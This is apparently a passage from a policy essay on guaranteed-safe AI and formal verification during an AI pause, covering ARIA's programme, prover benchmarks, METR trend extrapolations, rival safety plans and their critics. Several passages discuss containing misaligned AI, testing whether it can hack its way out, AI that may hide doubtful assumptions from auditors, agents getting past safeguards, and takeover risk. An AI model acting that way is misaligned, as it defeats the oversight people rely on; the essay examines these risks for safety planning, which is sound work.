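Even when a checker can reject every bad proof, the time an AI saves depends on whether experts can trust it, because the checker doesn't cover everything, including the world model. Suppose experts would need 100 days to write a world model by hand, and an AI can draft it in one. If the experts can rely on the AI to point out its doubtful assumptions, they might audit the draft in nine days, for a total of ten. If they have to assume that it may be hiding something, the audit might take 79 days, for a total of 80. At those rates, ten years of modelling would take one year with a trustworthy AI and eight with an untrustworthy one.

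A plan's schedule therefore depends on a forecast about alignment, even if the plan is meant to make alignment less important. ARIA says it is monitoring whether alignment methods keep working as AI becomes more capable, and whether it should assume that frontier models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030". If the models don't remain steerable, the audits will slow down just as the AI that needs a gatekeeper becomes more dangerous.

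## How to choose the capability level at which to slow down

If a slowdown starts later, the people building a gatekeeper have AI that is more useful to them but also more dangerous. If developers stop too early, AI can't write the models and proofs at the scale the plan needs, and people have to do the rest by hand. But if they wait too long, someone may already be able to cause the catastrophe the gatekeeper is meant to prevent.

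The lower limit of the *usable range* of capability is the weakest AI that could do its share of the verification work before the slowdown ends. The upper limit is the strongest AI that developers could run, with the safeguards they have, without a serious risk of catastrophe. If the lower limit is above the upper one, no capability level is suitable for the slowdown, and the plan has to change.

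The lower and upper limits both depend on the plan. A verified firewall requires much less AI capability than a model of the whole world. A longer slowdown reduces the lower limit, because people have more time to do what AI can't, and better security raises the upper limit. Capability also covers many skills, so an AI system could be brilliant at finding proofs but poor at breaking into computers. The range between the limits is wide if such skills develop separately, but it may not exist if they all come from the same general ability.

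### Why ARIA cancelled its machine-learning award

ARIA originally planned to pay for the abilities it needed. In June 2025, ARIA invited applications for the £18 million machine-learning award. HASH, a company that leads part of ARIA's programme, recalls that frontier models once seemed to need fine-tuning (extra training for a particular job) before they could use the programme's mathematical tools.

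By November, Dalrymple had changed his mind. He explained that a dedicated team had lost much of its value because he now expected frontier AI to supply many of the abilities by default. He told ARIA that, shortly before applications closed, he had mentioned to colleagues that he would probably select none of the applicants. ARIA's chief technology officer replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive.

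His evidence was that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected at the time. Measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, had exceeded expectations too. He said he was responding to a trend across four or five models rather than one impressive release. In its May 2026 thesis, ARIA again cited METR to explain the decision.

The decision made the programme depend on AI companies' progress, which a slowdown would restrain. Under the old plan, ARIA's own organisation might have kept training AI for verification while other developers paused. Now ARIA builds the tools and waits for AI companies to supply the AI. If a slowdown had begun in November 2025, the programme would have had to use the models available that month, with nobody to improve them.

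### What AI can prove when someone supplies the statement

Dalrymple's bet was right about proofs. The mathematical results that OpenAI published in October 2026 took, on average, about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. In papers dated 4 December, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which said that a certain kind of distorted four-dimensional sphere could not exist. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that Lean accepted a proof for one such sphere. One is enough to disprove the conjecture. OpenAI's papers also state that there are infinitely many such spheres, which the Lean proof does not cover.

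AI has made similar progress with proofs about software. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) tests EasyProver, a system that runs Anthropic's Fable 5 model without extra training. One agent divides a proof into parts and hands them to other agents, which can divide them again. The hardest proofs took more than 300 agents. No agent can change the statement it has to prove, and Lean checks the finished proof.

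| Test | What EasyProver had to settle | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PutnamBench | Problems from a university mathematics competition | 669 of 672 proved |
| International Mathematical Olympiad, 2026 | The year's six problems | All six proved |
| NTP4VC | Statements from industrial software verification | 597 of 600 proved or refuted |
| VERINA | Statements about small programs | All 189 proved or refuted |
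| AEGIS | Statements about working programs in the language Rust | 1,054 of 2,000 proved |

Ganguly and colleagues created AEGIS because the older tests had become too easy. Its programs solve competition problems, but they use ordinary computer arithmetic, loops and memory. A proof may have to show, for example, that no sum exceeds the space the computer sets aside for it. EasyProver had 30 minutes per statement and would presumably have proved more with more time. AEGIS also deliberately generates some false statements, which no system could prove. Even so, the 53 per cent score on AEGIS is a better guide than the near-perfect scores to how AI would do with a power-grid controller's software.

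### What AI can do when it has to write the statement

A proof is only as useful as the statement it proves. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. The example states that no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The statement is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

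Longer statements are much harder to check. Axiom, an AI company, has a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. A reader would have to understand about 5,600 lines of definitions to be sure what the proof establishes. The blogger had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important definitions. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main result. OpenAI had not said that the code did, but someone who saw only "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed so.

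The best evidence that the definitions in Axiom's theorem are right is that the proof works, since a mistake would probably have made the theorem false. But with a safety specification, a successful proof can be a bad sign, because forgetting to list a danger makes the specification easier to prove.

A verifier can accept a program without checking that it gives the right answer. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an existing method for writing verified programs. On 164 short tasks, with ten attempts at each, the verifier accepted 99.1 per cent of the programs. But 94.7 per cent of the accepted programs contained no formal statement of what the output should be, so the verifier had confirmed only properties such as that the program would finish. Vempaty and colleagues blame the way people report these scores, not the AI, because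 the instructions never asked for a formal statement of the output.

They also built their own system, which requires one. Between 11 and 15 per cent of its verified programs still failed tests that the AI had not seen. Their example of the problem is a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification only requires a result of zero or more, a program that always returns zero passes verification, even though the correct answer for 5, 3 and 7 is 7.

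*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of AI-written code in Lean, found a similar gap. In one experiment, at least one of three AI systems obtained a certificate for 109 of 161 tasks, but only 63 tasks had a result that passed the complete audit.

It therefore matters what AI has to write in a benchmark. *P³* (2026) distinguishes tests where people supply the program and its specification from tests where AI is given only a plain-language description and must write the program, specification and proof. VERINA can be used as the second, harder kind of test, but EasyProver only had to settle statements that someone else had written, so its perfect score isn't evidence that it can write specifications.

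*VeriContest* (2026) scores each skill separately on 1,006 programming problems. In May, the strongest of ten models wrote a correct program for 97.5 per cent of them, a correct specification for 57.2 per cent and a proof for 13.8 per cent. It did all three for 6.8 per cent. The proof score is probably out of date, given what EasyProver could do by October. There is less reason to assume that models have improved as fast at writing specifications.

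None of these tests involves a model of the physical world. A verifier can work from a program's text alone because the text determines what the program does, but nobody has such a text for a power grid. For scientific models, such as those of the climate or an epidemic, ARIA suggests that the goal may have to shift from proving a model correct to proving it consistent.

### What two more years of progress would add

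One argument for stopping later is that the missing abilities may also arrive by default. The usual evidence for this is METR's measurements. A model's *time horizon* is the length of software task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR (2026) found that the longest horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the doubling time was about 3.6 months and the longest horizon of any public model was 27 hours.

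At that rate, the horizon would double nearly seven times in two years (24 months ÷ 3.6). It would grow about a hundredfold, from 27 hours to 2,700, which is well over a year of full-time work. At the older doubling time of seven months, it would grow only 11-fold, to about seven weeks of work.

The doubling time looks fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) reanalysed the data in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by as much as 10 per cent. An error of that size would still turn the hundredfold increase into anything from 67-fold to 170-fold. Individual horizons are much less certain. In March 2026, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* gave a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. One reason is that METR had timed people on only five of the 31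 longest tasks in the set it was then using, and had estimated the times for the rest.

The time horizon describes how long a task AI can complete, not how quickly it works, so a hundredfold longer horizon would not make verification a hundred times faster. Equal multiples can also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from three minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

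The 50 per cent success rate is no great problem for proofs, because a checker rejects the failures and the AI can try again. For specifications and world models, people would have to work out which half of the AI's attempts were wrong.

AI also seems to be improving more slowly at this kind of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* cautions that the recent acceleration may be smaller for tasks whose answers are hard to check. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, which resembles writing a specification because the designer has to decide what counts as success. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. The best recent models did reach "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below" a year earlier, but nobody has measured a doubling time for this skill.

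Results inside companies may be worse still. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations from METR's trend with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If the 33-fold gap were only a delay, it would equal 18 months of progress at METR's rate, but Naam finds that the gap is growing.

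Suppose a ten-year project needs six years to find proofs, three to write and audit the world model, and one to agree on the specification. If AI found the proofs a hundred times faster but changed nothing else, the project would still take just over four years. Waiting two years for that AI before starting would save about four years, but most of that saving is probably available already, and AI would become much more dangerous during the wait.

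### Three rules for what to stop

| Rule | Gain for verification | Remaining danger | Difficulty of drawing the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop all frontier training | More time, with whatever AI researchers can buy | Companies can use existing models to prepare for the next ones | Moderate: deciding which training counts |
| Stop training, but reserve existing models for verification | More time and much more of today's AI | Agents may misbehave, or do forbidden research labelled as verification | High: judging the purpose of each use |
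| Allow narrow provers and restrict general agents | Better proofs, but little help with models and specifications | Lower if the provers are really narrow, though they could find flaws for attackers to use | Very high: the best provers use general models |

Stopping all frontier training is the simplest rule to state, but it still has to cover the later stages of training and needs a means of enforcement. Its main weakness is that it doesn't govern how existing AI is used. Verification researchers would compete with paying customers for access, while AI companies could use their strongest models to design better algorithms for use after the ban ended.

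Reserving existing models for verification would help much more, because a model can become more useful without further training. EasyProver's results came from organising many copies of a general model and giving them good tools. Computers no longer used for training could run far more of those copies. Developers could also give verification teams access to unreleased models, although this would mean using the most dangerous systems.

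Verification research overlaps with capabilities research. Ganguly and colleagues point out that their tasks can serve as training exercises for AI, since Lean can mark every answer automatically. A pause spent on verification would therefore leave developers with a large collection of new exercises. The rule would need to specify who may keep them and whether anyone may train on them later. An auditor could enforce a short list of approved projects more easily than a general permission to do "verification".

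Exempting narrow provers from the slowdown would let proof-finding improve while other AI capabilities did not advance. This exemption would have made more sense in 2024, when developers commonly trained specialized models on collections of proofs. EasyProver is built on a general model, and its agents can write files and run commands in an isolated environment. An exemption that covered such a system would also allow a general agent, but limiting it to models trained on mathematics and computer science might exclude the best provers.

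Even a narrow prover would have some dangerous uses. When it refutes the claim that a program is secure, it may produce an input that breaks the program, which an attacker can use to get in as well as the owner to fix the flaw. A narrow prover would also bring little progress on specifications and models of the physical world, where AI needs the most help.

The second of the three rules looks best for a guaranteed-safe plan. AI can already find many of the proofs, so a ban on training would set verification back less than it would have in 2024. The third rule would mostly improve the part of the work that AI already does well, and it would require regulators to draw a distinction that doesn't fit the leading systems.

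### Whether the range exists, and how much margin to leave

The usable range probably exists for a single piece of software, such as a firewall, and today's models are probably in it. They can prove useful statements about real programs, and the specification is small enough for experts to review. Whether the range exists for a power grid is less certain, because someone also has to model the physical system, but people already know a great deal about grids and could do more of the modeling themselves.

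Nobody has shown that the range exists for a model good enough to end the acute risk period. If Kolly and Segerie are right about the self-improvement threshold, it doesn't, because the lower limit is above the upper one. A plan to end that period could accept a longer slowdown and have people do more of the modelling, or it could protect fewer things. Continuing until AI can write the model would make sense only with good evidence that such AI could be contained.

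The upper limit may also be close. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a METR investigation at Anthropic, which found that AI capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to three times). AI's own research probably accounted for most of the acceleration, and METR saw no bottleneck to further acceleration. Mowshowitz thinks a simple extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away.

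Outsiders can't easily check that finding. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR was also substantially uncertain how to interpret what it saw. If a slowdown is to begin at a certain capability level, whoever decides that AI has reached that level needs access to such evidence.

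Developers also need to decide to stop well before AI becomes too dangerous. Suppose, for illustration, that this happens at a time horizon of 1,000 hours. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in the human completion times could make the measured horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. If developers took six months to halt after deciding to, the horizon would grow 3.2-fold in that time at METR's rate. To allow for both, they would have to decide to stop at a measured horizon of about 137 hours. At the same rate, AI would go from 27 hours in November 2026 to 137 hours in a little over eight months.

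A time horizon is convenient for such a calculation, but it would make a poor trigger on its own because it measures neither danger nor skill at verification. For the lower limit, a regulator could give an AI a plain-language description of a real system and have experts count the errors in the specification and model the AI writes. For the upper limit, the regulator could track how much AI speeds up AI research and how often agents get past their safeguards. If AI reaches the upper limit before it is good enough to finish the verification work, developers should still stop.

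## How to decide what research a pause should pay for

Winning a pause would not settle how to use it. Guaranteed-safe AI would compete for money, people and computing power with at least five other programmes, and some of them need a different kind of pause. Someone choosing between them can ask five things about each one:

- how long it needs
- what it leaves behind if the pause ends early
- whether it needs the most advanced AI
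- whether outsiders can tell that it has succeeded
- how much useful AI people could have under it

The second deserves a lot of weight, because agreements between rivals often collapse. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander points out that the START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades, but the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. His post introduces *AI 2040*, also called Plan A, which is the AI Futures Project's plan to delay superintelligence until 2040.

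### The rival programmes

One option is to study the kinds of AI that companies already build. Some researchers try to work out what happens inside a neural network (interpretability), and others train and test models to see how they behave. Amodei favours using the time this way, and Plan A includes such work too. Its researchers would deliberately create misaligned AI systems under tight control and test, for example, whether those systems can hack well enough to escape.

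Some doubt that this research will lead far enough. Kolly and Segerie explain that davidad's architecture assumes nobody will be able to reverse-engineer an arbitrary network, so it would be easier to build an understandable world model from scratch. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its draft agreement rejects present methods altogether as a route to superhuman AI. If MIRI is right, understanding these methods better may mainly show why developers should abandon them.

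Plan A relies mostly on AI-assisted alignment research. Companies would train AI up to the level of the most gifted humans by the mid-2030s and then stop. Billions of copies would spend roughly a decade on alignment, among other problems. Nobody would have to trust the AI at first, because its data centres would have connections so slow that stealing a model over the network would take decades, and AI systems from other companies and countries would monitor everything it did. The AI would first help make itself trustworthy enough for the rest of the work.

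*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a related plan for a company that leads its rivals by only one to 12 months. The company would keep scaling until its AI could take over both AI research and safety research, and then spend most of its lead making that AI reliable. A later pause yields more safety research per month. But according to the roadmap, AI beyond that level would add little, because people would have to hold it back until they understood its work well enough to check it. Even under this plan, the roadmap describes an AI takeover as "arguably the most likely outcome".

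MIRI (2024) hoped instead that humanity would hold off powerful AI "for long enough to develop human intelligence augmentation, uploading" or some other way out of danger. Uploading, or whole brain emulation, means running a copy of a person's brain on a computer. The resulting smarter people would then solve alignment. The roadmap estimates, with "very low confidence", that emulation might take three to five years once fairly powerful AI exists, given an enormous effort that might cost trillions of dollars. That estimate would not apply during a pause that prevented such AI.

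Biological enhancement could take much longer. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one of the plan's authors says he thinks it is almost impossible to raise the whole world's intelligence by three standard deviations within 30 years. That increase would make an average person brighter than about 99.9 per cent of people today. He finds a small group of exceptional children more plausible, but worries that they might use their intelligence to build superintelligence faster. The commenter he was answering expects that most enhanced people would not want to race to build it and would try to stop those who did.

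Theoretical work on agents aims to explain mathematically how a goal-directed system behaves before anyone builds a powerful one. Another commenter on the announcement prefers this approach and cites MIRI, John Wentworth and Steven Byrnes as examples. The commenter says computing power is almost useless for their work, and probably will be for a few decades, so even a very strict pause would not hold them back. But MIRI recalls that by December 2020, Soares had judged that the research push it began in 2017 had "largely failed". A ten-year effort could still succeed, but this record is a reason not to promise results by a particular date.

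The last programme would strengthen institutions and defences. The same Plan A author suggests requiring developers to prove that their systems are safe, improving public reasoning, and spreading open-source lie detectors and monitoring that protects privacy. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* adds that the extra decade should be used to spread AI's power widely and keep the transition reversible. This work is useful with or without a pause. It could improve the decision about whether to build a dangerous system, but it cannot make such a system safe.

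The table gives a rough judgement on each programme. The only published time estimate in it is the one for emulation.

| Programme | Time needed | What remains if the pause ends early | Need for frontier AI | Whether outsiders can check success | Useful AI it permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed-safe AI | Months for some software, years for a grid, unknown for the world | Verified software, proof tools, partial models | Today's AI for proofs, better AI for large models | Yes, relative to the world model | Systems in well-understood fields |
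| Study of existing models | First results within months, no clear end | Better tests and monitoring | Yes, as the thing to study | Partly, by repeating the tests | Most of today's AI |
| AI-assisted alignment | Months to a decade | Research results, but also stronger AI that may be misaligned | Yes, the strongest that people can control | Partly, as far as people understand the results | The most |
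| Theory of agents | Unknown | Ideas that may be hard to apply | No | Yes for a theorem, less so for its relevance | Whatever the pause allows |
| Human enhancement | 3 to 5 years after powerful AI for emulation, decades for whole populations | Very little | Yes for emulation | Yes for intelligence, hardly for wisdom | Whatever the pause allows |
| Institutions and defences | Useful from the start | Nearly everything | No | Only roughly | Whatever the pause allows |

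AI-assisted alignment fares worst if the pause ends early. If Plan A's agreement broke down in 2036, both countries would have AI as capable as the most gifted humans, might not yet know how to align it, and would be free to race.

### Objections to guaranteed-safe AI as the first choice

Andrew Dickson made the most detailed case against guaranteed-safe AI in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He starts with the lander that put NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Its engineers proved that the onboard software would run as designed, but nobody proved that the lander would land. By one analysis, software accounts for about 20 per cent of the failure risk in Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave about 80 per cent of that risk.

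Dickson thinks the most serious AI threats are the hardest to model. To predict what a new virus would do to a person, he argues, you would have to simulate a body of about 36 trillion cells for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. You would also need precise data about the body's initial state, and Google took years to map a millionth of a human brain.

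*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Nora Ammann, 2025) answers these points. A model can be accurate without being exact. It may predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, and a guarantee can rest on that prediction if it is true. Ammann would check whether any of a virus's proteins could get it into a human cell, which doesn't require simulating a body. The check would also rule out some useful gene therapies. In a comment on the reply, Omohundro suggests an even simpler safeguard, a DNA synthesiser that makes only sequences a biosafety board has approved.

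This answers the objection about starting data and weakens the one about simulation, but it doesn't show that such a cautious model would let an AI do enough. A commenter on Dalrymple and colleagues' paper gives the example of a gatekeeper for software. If its world model can't tell safe code from code that exploits an unknown flaw, the gatekeeper can never let any code run. But telling them apart may take almost as much intelligence as the AI has.

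A supporter of proof-carrying code raises a similar problem in the comments on Dickson's essay. A programmer can prove that a program will withstand attacks, but proving that it won't trigger an unknown bug in someone else's old database server would require a model of every system the program might reach. Omohundro would redesign the world's infrastructure so that people can verify it, but he expects the transition to be very hard and possibly deadly.

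Dickson also argues that AI will help with proofs long before it helps much with models and specifications, and that only superintelligence will help much with those, by which time it will be too late. Ammann expected AI assistants to write formal models much as they already wrote code, with experts checking the results. The evidence so far favours Dickson on the order, since AI can now prove far more than in any example either of them could cite then, but is still much worse at writing specifications. We don't yet know whether the help will come too late, which depends partly on whether a pause lets developers keep training better AI.

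Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing software, likes formal verification but thinks its advocates claim too much. He makes three main objections in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*.

The first objection is that even a small modern AI model has billions of parameters, far too many for verification tools. Ammann largely agrees, but replies that the guarantee concerns the world model, not the parameters of a large AI. Omohundro adds that a gatekeeper doesn't have to examine those parameters either. That is a good answer for an AI whose every action goes through a gatekeeper, but it helps less if the plan is to verify a large trained controller in advance.

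Second, Hatfield-Dodds says that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. Ammann replies, as the 2024 paper does, that a world model at least makes its assumptions explicit. The objection is still valid, but it applies to the rival programmes too.

Third, Hatfield-Dodds doubts that the world could settle for AI that only builds verified tools. He argues that ordinary software won't match machine learning at what machine learning does best, and that anyone can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answer. Omohundro replies that developers can keep machine learning as long as a gatekeeper stands between the AI and the world. But he warns that even models small enough for a phone may become dangerous. Someone would have to stop people from running such models without a gatekeeper,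 so some restraint would have to continue after the pause.

In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when they argue that the approach is feasible, but about advanced AI in general when they argue that it is important. In the reply, Ammann accepts the point about feasibility, recommending the approach for power grids, supply chains and research processes, but not for chatbots or anything that depends on what particular individuals will do. Ammann answers the point about importance by arguing that many narrow applications could add up to broad protection.

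Another commenter asked how much economically valuable work formal checks could cover. Ammann gave no figure in reply. In a worked example for ARIA, Dalrymple assumed that only about 17 per cent of the value of unrestricted AI would be available during the wait.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has a more concrete test, which is whether anyone could use davidad's approach to build a provably safe robot factory. He doubted it, and argued in a comment on Kolly and Segerie's article that AI would have to manage at least that much to be useful. He also asked how the approach would handle household robots, or software that an AI writes for people to run.

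Ammann describes a design that might help, though without discussing the factory. An advanced controller runs the plant while a simpler one stands by. The verifier has to prove only that for the next couple of steps the simpler controller could still bring the plant back to safety, not that the advanced one will always be safe. This might work for the machines on the factory floor, but it would not cover what the robots do after they leave, so Greenblatt's doubt is mostly unanswered. He wanted small prototypes that tested the hardest assumptions early, and he expected the prototypes to fail.

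### A proof as the condition for ending a pause

The best argument for funding guaranteed-safe AI anyway is that it could make it easier for countries to agree to end a pause. Suppose the United States and China have both stopped, and an American company announces that its new system is safe. If the company offers test results as evidence, Chinese officials will want to see the model and how it was trained, which the company wants to keep secret. Even then, they may think the tests were too easy. If the company offers a proof instead, the officials can verify it with their own checker.

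Ammann therefore sees proofs as a way for parties who don't trust each other to coordinate. The company might not even have to disclose the system if it used a *zero-knowledge proof*, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

The two governments would first have to agree on a world model, a specification and a checker. The best time would be the start of the pause, when neither knows whose system will pass first and so neither can easily tilt the standard in its own favour. Later, a developer would submit a certificate. Once both governments had checked it and inspectors had confirmed that the certified system was the one in the data centre, the restriction would end for that system only.

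The inspectors are necessary because of Dickson's last objection. A proof describes a machine, and it is hard to tell whether the machine in front of you is the same one. Dickson concludes that such proofs would need intensive, continuous inspections, which AI companies would probably refuse. Ammann proposes cryptographic authentication and flexHEG chips, but accepts that people would also have to trust the hardware, and replacing the old chips could take years. The objection is much weaker during a pause, though, because inspectors enforcing the pause would already be in the data centres.

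It is harder to decide what to do if nobody finds a proof, since even a safe system may lack one. If a proof is the only way to end the pause, a government that has waited six years may leave the agreement. A government in a hurry will also press for a world model that includes few dangers.

A proof of this kind also wouldn't justify building superintelligence. Ammann intends the approach for AI that is too dangerous to deal with directly but can't yet discover and exploit new laws of physics by computation alone. Proofs are therefore better suited to lifting a pause one use at a time, such as for a grid controller or a drug factory, than to ending it all at once.

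Among the rival programmes, Plan A comes closest to offering a shared standard. Both countries would raise a limit on AI capability together, and before each increase they could check whether experts and AI systems acting as attackers had broken the containment. *Total research transparency would be nice* praises the plan for letting each side work on safety without worrying that the other is cutting corners. But the two governments would still have to judge how well a stronger AI could escape, and Alexander says none of these controls would hold a true superintelligence.

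The other programmes offer less. Two governments could run the same interpretability tools on the same model, but there is no agreed measure of when they understand it well enough. A theory of agents might one day produce a suitable theorem, but inspectors would again have to check that it applies to a real system. Enhanced humans would be better judges, but the Chinese government would have little reason to accept the judgement of enhanced Americans. Institutions can apply a standard, but someone else has to supply it first.

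Plan A may also aim for a proof eventually. In its best case, according to Alexander, researchers would replace today's AI with "some sort of more mathematical AI" and prove that it was aligned, or at least that it would accept correction.

### What to fund in 90 days, two years and ten years

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) also sorts plans by the time available. International cooperation might provide ten years, the US government one to three years, and a leading company's head start two to nine months. The choices in this table are judgements, and someone with a different view of the objections could reasonably choose differently.

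| Length of pause | Fund first | Fund as well | Leave for later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | Tests and containment of existing models | Verified software to protect those models from theft | New theory, large world models, enhancement |
| Two years | AI-assisted alignment, using AI that people can control | Guaranteed-safe prototypes in two or three fields, and a draft standard for lifting the pause | A model of the whole world, emulation |
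| Ten years | AI-assisted alignment or guaranteed-safe AI, depending on what the pause forbids | Theory, institutions and a small emulation programme | Enhancement of whole populations |

In 90 days, teams can do little more than finish work they have already begun. Testing and containing existing models comes first because the results are useful as soon as the pause ends. Verified software is a strong candidate for second. Ammann points out that proving a program has no exploitable bugs helps only defenders, while an AI that finds bugs helps attackers just as much. Hatfield-Dodds replied that better software security would be great but isn't really an AI safety agenda. It is closer to one during a pause, because a country that stole the leading model could ignore the agreement and build on it.

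Two years is long enough to test the central claim of guaranteed-safe AI. A team could try to verify the controller of a small automated factory while independent experts looked for dangers missing from its world model. If the proof held but the experts kept finding serious omissions, the sponsors would learn that Greenblatt was right without first spending a decade on the approach. AI-assisted alignment should still get more money over two years, because it can use general AI straight away and doesn't depend on a complete model. The draft standard for lifting the pause would cost little, and governments could reuse it if they extended the agreement.

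In a ten-year pause, which research to fund first depends on what the pause forbids. Plan A lets developers train stronger AI under supervision, which would give AI-assisted alignment the tools it needs, so it should come first. Guaranteed-safe AI would benefit from the same tools, especially for writing world models. Under MIRI's draft agreement, developers couldn't train stronger AI, and AI-assisted alignment would have to rely on today's systems. These systems are already good at finding proofs, and human experts could spend the decade working on the world models and specifications. Guaranteed-safe AI would then be the better first choice, provided the early prototypes had worked.

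Even a ten-year pause may not be extended. Under Plan A, inspectors would miss about 1.5 per cent of existing chips, and Alexander reports an estimate that a country could use that many to set off an intelligence explosion in somewhat more than a decade. Sponsors should therefore ask every programme for useful results after two years and again after five. They should give only small-scale funding to work that can't meet those deadlines, such as emulation and most theory.

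## What to do if no slowdown comes

By December 2026 no government had agreed to wait as long as guaranteed-safe plans assume, so anyone judging such a plan needs to know what its proponents would do without that time. The Open Agency Architecture has one sentence on the subject. If any of davidad's four hypotheses was false, he expected people to find out before deploying the system, which would make the attempt "a flop rather than a catastrophe".

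### Whose failure would be a flop

Suppose the coalition starts work in 2027, and by 2033 its verifier still can't prove that any policy is safe. The members don't deploy anything, so their system harms nobody. But a developer outside the coalition has had six years to build AI without proofs, and that AI could cause a catastrophe. The 2022 proposal has no instructions for this case. Members might also be worse off for having held back, like a player who waits alone in Dalrymple's later game for ARIA.

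Even in the coalition's own system, some failures are easier to notice than others. Everyone can see when the verifier can't handle the policies, because it produces no proof. But if the world model leaves out what rooftop solar panels do when the voltage dips, the proof still succeeds, and the city discovers the problem only after deployment. The members could also satisfy every safety condition on their list and then learn that the list was incomplete. Such failures are harmless only if the audits catch these gaps before deployment.

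davidad already thought of the architecture as a fallback. In the comments he called it "a compromise (or, if you're optimistic, a contingency plan)". A contingency plan that needs an international consortium and a model of much of the world is not much help if time turns out to be shorter still.

Tegmark, Omohundro and Russell all signed the 2024 position paper with Dalrymple, so they share its answer, an "anytime" portfolio that doesn't require a slowdown. The portfolio is meant to provide the best protection available when dangerous AI arrives, though that may not be enough. Parts of Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 plan, such as provably secure servers, would also work without a global rule on chips.

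Aguirre and Bengio planned more directly for a refusal to slow down. Aguirre would let the United States resume AI development, and Bengio designed his nonprofit laboratories for a world where regulation has failed.

### How ARIA changed course

ARIA went furthest in replacing its plan with one that doesn't need a slowdown. Its 2024 programme had relied on persuading rivals to use powerful AI only through gatekeepers and to accept a wait of less than 15 years.

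After cancelling its machine-learning award in November 2025, ARIA dropped a planned funding round for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment such as a power grid. Projects from the first round could finish, and a few might get extensions. ARIA had wanted those projects to demonstrate a much safer way to offer AI to customers than general-purpose chat. That made sense as long as the most dangerous AI might stay out of public reach, but ARIA concluded that progress at the frontier had disproved that assumption. Putting a gatekeeper in front of one company's model does little to stop an attacker who can get a similar model that has no gatekeeper.

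Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before it began, replaced Dalrymple as director, and he became its technical adviser. In the May 2026 thesis under her name, ARIA wrote that "timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely". ARIA would instead work on *societal resilience*, which here means making software and infrastructure much harder to break.

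Cybersecurity came first because ARIA considered the need urgent and the chances of success unusually good. Dalrymple had given ARIA another reason the previous November. He thought that the programme had to make a difference sooner than planned, and that in information technology people find out faster whether something works.

On 20 May 2026, ARIA offered £20 million for the new work. Three to six teams would build security software and prove its key properties, and an independent team would try to break it. The teams would work in eight-week cycles, with six weeks for building and proving, one for the attack and one for choosing the next target. The project runs from September 2026 to the end of November 2027, enough time for at most eight cycles.

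Teams that join late will get fewer. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, a second batch of applications was due on 31 October. By early December, ARIA had not announced the first teams on its programme page.

ARIA has kept some of its older ambitions. The ARIA thesis lists energy, transport and medical devices as later applications, and ARIA hopes that working examples will change what people in AI governance think is achievable. If nobody is persuaded, a verified component still protects whoever installs it, whereas the 2024 plan would have failed.

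### What a verified firewall would prove

When ARIA interviewed Dalrymple, his leading example was a formally verified firewall for connections between two fixed points over the open internet. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once linked their sites with dedicated wires. Many of these links now run over the internet, so an attacker in another country can send data to them.

Suppose a grid's control room sends commands to a distant substation. The operator puts a small gateway at each end so the old equipment doesn't have to change. The gateway at the substation should pass on a command only if the control room's gateway sent it and nobody altered it on the way.

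The ARIA funding call sketches a specification for a close relative, a server for SSH, the protocol that administrators use to log in to remote machines. Adapted to the gateway, the main claims would be:

- The gateway handles any sequence of bytes from the network as the protocol requires, or rejects it.
- No malformed message can corrupt the gateway's memory.
- The gateway opens a session only after the other side has completed a valid login, whatever order events happen in.

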